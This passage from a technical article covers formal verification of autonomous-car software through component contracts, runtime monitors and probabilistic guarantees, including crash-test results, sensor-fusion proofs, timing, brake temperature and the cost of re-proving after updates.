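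They then ran InterFuser in the 144 scenarios under two weather conditions, and it crashed in 62 of the 288 runs. The last column of the table counts only violations during the unbroken period of danger before a crash.

| Contract | Runs with a violation | Crashes preceded by a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole driving program | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |

Perception and control were both at fault in 51 of the 57 crashes where the program failed to brake as required, perception alone in five and control alone in one. Goyal and colleagues next split control into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. Both components violated their contracts before 41 crashes, the planner alone before eight and the decision component alone before three.

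In three other crashes, neither the driving program nor its components broke a contract. Goyal and colleagues traced these to a mistake in their own crash test. The monitor had recorded a frontal collision when another car hit the test car from behind and dragged it along. Contracts can therefore also expose errors in the test equipment.

The proof did not apply to about half the runs. In 146 of them, the traffic broke a contract about the surroundings, usually because another car cut in too closely. By the study's calculation, the car could have avoided only one of the 62 crashes by braking in time. That count may be too low, because the calculation assumes braking at 4.6 m/s². At 5 m/s, the programs' top speed, a car needs 2.7 metres to stop when braking at 4.6 m/s², but only 0.8 metres at 15 m/s².

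### Components that nobody can inspect

InterFuser's code is public, but a commercial car may contain software from competing suppliers who keep their code secret. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) discuss this problem in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, using a converted Citroën Mehari as their example. The car has cameras that watch the driver and the road, and cameras on poles in Modena, Italy, send it the predicted movements of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users over the mobile network. If the driver seems drowsy or a collision is imminent, the car takes over and performs a safety manoeuvre.

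Each of these components is sometimes wrong, and the accuracy of the whole system is hard to derive from the accuracies of its parts. Burgio and colleagues propose that suppliers publish contracts stating their components' assumptions and guarantees, and that engineers use these to prove the combination correct without seeing the code. Monitors would then check that the contracts hold while the car drives, using methods that allow for uncertain readings. They report no such proof or experiment, and leave trying the techniques on their vehicle to future work.

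A contract monitor needs only a component's inputs and outputs, so it can check a component whose code is secret. Besides "satisfied" and "violated", it needs a verdict for obligations that are still pending. Two seconds after a yellow flag arrives, for example, the car in the example may still be doing 61 m/s without having missed its deadline. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which applies contract monitors to language-model agents, includes such a verdict. Monitoring still does not work for perception contracts in a real car, because checking them requires the true positions, which VIVAS got from its simulator.

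Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, offer a partial answer to the question of overall accuracy. Their tool combines three kinds of evidence: proofs, simulated tests and guarantees that the user takes on trust. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, both hold together with a probability of at least

*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1.

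If each of the seven yellow-flag contracts held in 99.9 per cent of cases, the deadline would hold in at least 99.3 per cent, even if the failures were related.

The tool was tested on a simulated emergency braking system that uses the median reading from three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reading. This covered 35 per cent of the simulated situations without any tests, so all the testing time could go to the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, the tool showed with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs. Without the sensor guarantees, the lower bound was 91.55 per cent at the same confidence level.

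The method gives a stronger guarantee from the same amount of testing, but that guarantee still allows a failure in one run out of 18. It also depends on the sensor guarantees and on the assumption that the brakes are 99 per cent reliable. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Six gaps between the proof and the car

**The requirement misses part of the rule.** The yellow-flag proof covers only the speed limit. A car that waits forever behind a spun car satisfies that limit, as does one that never leaves its pit box. Formulas can also contain mistakes. As printed, the VIVAS perception contract limits only errors that make another car seem too close, although the dangerous errors make it seem too far away. Engineers can ask race officials to review the requirements, and can run the formulas on recorded races to look for verdicts the officials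 disagree with. Neither check covers situations that have not occurred and that nobody has imagined.

**The model differs from the code.** Engineers can derive the model from the code, as König and colleagues did, or from the file used to generate the code, such as the XML file for Raji and colleagues' mission planner. Neither approach covers errors in the translation tools or in other programs that supply the planner's inputs. A monitor can detect some of these errors on the road, as in the Autoware study, but the proof no longer applies once the car behaves in a way the model doesn't allow.

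**The timing differs on the real computer.** On the TII EuroRacing car, processing data from one LiDAR took 5 milliseconds on average but 43 in the worst of 16,600 runs. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) covers methods for bounding the total delay from sensor to actuator, including the time taken by messages in between. Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, find that existing models of these delays don't handle Autoware's queues and feedback loops well. They propose splitting the overall deadline into local ones, much as the contracts above split the half-second.

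Changing the order in which programs run can also reduce delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports a worst delay between LiDAR and collision estimate of under 25 milliseconds in a simulated Autoware, 63 per cent less than with the standard scheduler. But the worst delay in a test is not an upper bound, and no scheduler can shorten the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

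**A perception guarantee holds only with some probability.** Engineers can carry that probability through to the final result, as Vin and colleagues do. Even a small chance of failure adds up over many flags. If the car meets the deadline in 99.3 per cent of cases and failures are independent, the chance of missing it at least once in 100 yellow flags is about 50 per cent. A sensor that has become dirty or moved out of position since the tests may do worse.

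**A physical assumption fails.** The friction of the carbon-ceramic brakes on the Abu Dhabi cars varies with temperature (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles*). The Munich team's software applies the brakes lightly during normal driving, which heats them to their operating temperature of about 450 °C within one lap. It stops doing so once they are warm or after a set number of laps, so a long slow period might cool them again. An assumption of warm tyres can also be false, even for a whole race. In the 2021 final at Indianapolis, the TII EuroRacing car's tyres peaked at between 45 and 58 °C, against a nominal temperature of about 80 °C.

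The planner can use a lower braking rate whenever the measured temperatures are low. If the assumed rate is still too high, an anti-lock system like the Munich team's helps keep the car stable, but it does so by reducing the brake pressure. Temperature readings do not show oil or water on the track ahead, which the car may detect only when it brakes.

**A software update invalidates the proof.** An automatic check can repeat the proof for every new version and keep unverified versions off the car, but it can still miss indirect effects. For example, if a new perception program uses more processor time, the unchanged trajectory planner may no longer meet the timing requirements in its contract.

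### Software that changes every week

Many engineers would object that proof takes too much work for software under active development. Burgio and colleagues list the time and expertise required, and the difficulty of adapting to updates, among the main obstacles. Earlier proofs support this objection. The motorway proof for moving incidents needed 453 manual steps, and some of the proofs for the small racing car took hundreds of hours of processor time. Updates to the proof tools also create work, as Ishii found with KeYmaera X.

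Contracts reduce the work because engineers need to recheck only the component that changed. If a new trajectory planner takes 0.06 seconds instead of 0.04, the total delay becomes 0.52 seconds, and engineers only have to redo a sum. If the team tests the car as a whole, it strictly has to start again after every change, and the 1,000 clean runs from the earlier example would take 25 hours at 90 seconds each.

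A rule change takes more work because it alters the contracts themselves, though the structure of the proof stays the same. If officials lower the yellow-flag limit to 60 mph, the guarantees of the mission planner, the trajectory planner and the controller all change, and the deadline grows to 5.4 seconds.

Proofs are also becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand. The AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for a drone of similar complexity in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verifies every step, so a mistake by the AI cannot produce a false proof. But ScenicProver derives the statements to be proved from the contracts, so an error in a contract leads to a correct proof of the wrong statement.

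Runtime monitors avoid most of the repeated proof work, because the team can replace the planner every week and keep the proof of a checker such as the Munich Supervisor. However, a new planner that often fails the check causes needless stops, and the checker needs a new proof when the rules or the car change.

The objection is therefore strongest for large learned components, because even a small change in training means repeating long calculations or tests. It is weak for the flag decoder and the mission planner, whose models are small enough for a model checker to examine after every change.
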